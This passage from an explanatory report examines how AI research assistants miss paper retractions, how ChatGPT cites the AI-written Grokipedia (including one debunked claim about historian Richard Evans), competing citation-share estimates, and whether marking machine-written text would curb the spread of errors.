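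The first retraction was famous. AI2 Scholar QA and the "deep research" modes of several general assistants mentioned it, but four other tools summarised the paper without any warning. The second retraction had attracted hardly any comment, and this time AI2 Scholar QA missed it too. Tay suspects that AI2 Scholar QA had relied on criticism in other articles to identify the first.

Undermind failed the first test and passed the second, apparently because its record of the second paper had "RETRACTED" in the title. The OpenAI and Gemini deep research modes passed by finding a Retraction Watch post on the open web. In this case, a wider search gave better protection than a curated collection of papers, though one would expect the opposite for invented references.

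Two papers are far too few to rank the tools, and their makers may have improved them since. Still, the tests show that an assistant can fail to mention a paper's retraction even when its records correctly list it, as the assistants from scite and Primo did.

Models did even worse with uploaded files. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised a PDF with "RETRACTED" printed across its pages and gave no warning. Tay often had to ask specifically whether a paper was retracted before a model detected the stamp.

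Scopus AI seems to avoid the problem by excluding retracted papers from its search. Tay recommends this as the default and notes that developers can use Retraction Watch's database for free. The filter would miss most of the microscopy papers, because hardly any journals have retracted them. It also can't catch an unretracted paper that repeats a retracted claim, or a citation to a nonexistent paper, which can't be retracted.

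### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. Its articles come from the company's language model, Grok. The Indian Express's *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times* describes tests by the Guardian in which ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. In one answer, ChatGPT repeated a debunked claim about the historian Richard Evans's work as an expert witness in David Irving's trial.

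The tests show that the claim was published, retrieved and repeated, but they don't show whether a reader then republished it. Grok may have made the mistake itself or taken it from an earlier source. ChatGPT could also have learned the claim in training and added the citation afterwards.

The Guardian chose the questions, so its nine citations don't show how common such citations are. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* gives figures from the marketing firm Ahrefs, which found Grokipedia in about 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts (1.9%), compared with about 21% for English Wikipedia. The News International's *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* has the same figures, but both outlets took them from The Verge, so they count as one source.

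Both outlets also report that Profound, another marketing firm, estimates Grokipedia's share of ChatGPT's daily citations at 0.01 to 0.02%. If each response had ten citations and those that cited Grokipedia did so once, the Ahrefs figure would imply a share of about 0.19%, at least nine times as high. The firms probably asked very different questions. BrightEdge, a third firm, says that assistants mostly use Grokipedia for niche factual queries, where they may have few other pages to compare it with.

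Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports a later Ahrefs count of 356,200 AI citations for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia. Grokipedia's citations were about 9% of Wikipedia's in the earlier count and 1.4% in this one. The ratio may really have fallen, or the two counts may cover different assistants.

Grokipedia can also create false corroboration when it adds no new information. Some of its articles carry a notice that they are adapted from Wikipedia, so an assistant that cites both encyclopedias may be citing the same text twice.

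Readers can correct a mistake on Wikipedia themselves, although the wrong date for the Casio watch shows that this can take years. On Grokipedia, they can only suggest a change. A Lawfare investigation quoted by Techdirt found that the site had stopped reviewing suggestions in April 2026. Users' requests to add SpaceX's stock market launch in June remained "in review". If the site also leaves reported errors in place, assistants can keep finding them.

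Wikipedia also restricts AI-written text, which could stop some errors before assistants retrieve them, provided editors recognise the text. An invented reference can reveal that AI wrote a passage, but a fluent paragraph that misreports a real source looks much like one written by a careless person.

OpenAI replied to the Guardian that ChatGPT filters out links associated with severe harm and shows its sources. A filter for severe harm would probably not block a page that misdescribes a historian's work in court. Showing sources helps only readers who look at them, and few participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues did.

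### Marking machine-written text

Search systems could at least recognise machine-written pages if those pages carried a mark. The mark might be a visible label or provenance metadata, information about a text's history that travels with the file. It could also be a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that software can detect. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form. Voluntary labels seem rare, judging by the pages Allaham and Diakopoulos checked.

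Marks on AI-generated text would miss much of what went wrong in these cases. Metadata is lost when someone copies a sentence into a new document, and a single date or reference is too short to hold a reliable watermark. The microscopy phrase probably began as a scanning or translation error, and people invented bixonimania. None of the cases shows how much marking would reduce the spread of errors.

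Grokipedia is openly written by AI, yet ChatGPT cites it. Marking pages as AI-written can break the loop only if search systems act on the mark. Removing every marked page could make answers less accurate, as filtering did in the simulations by Chen and colleagues. A search system could instead look for a marked page's own sources, but it would still have to work out whether those sources were independent.
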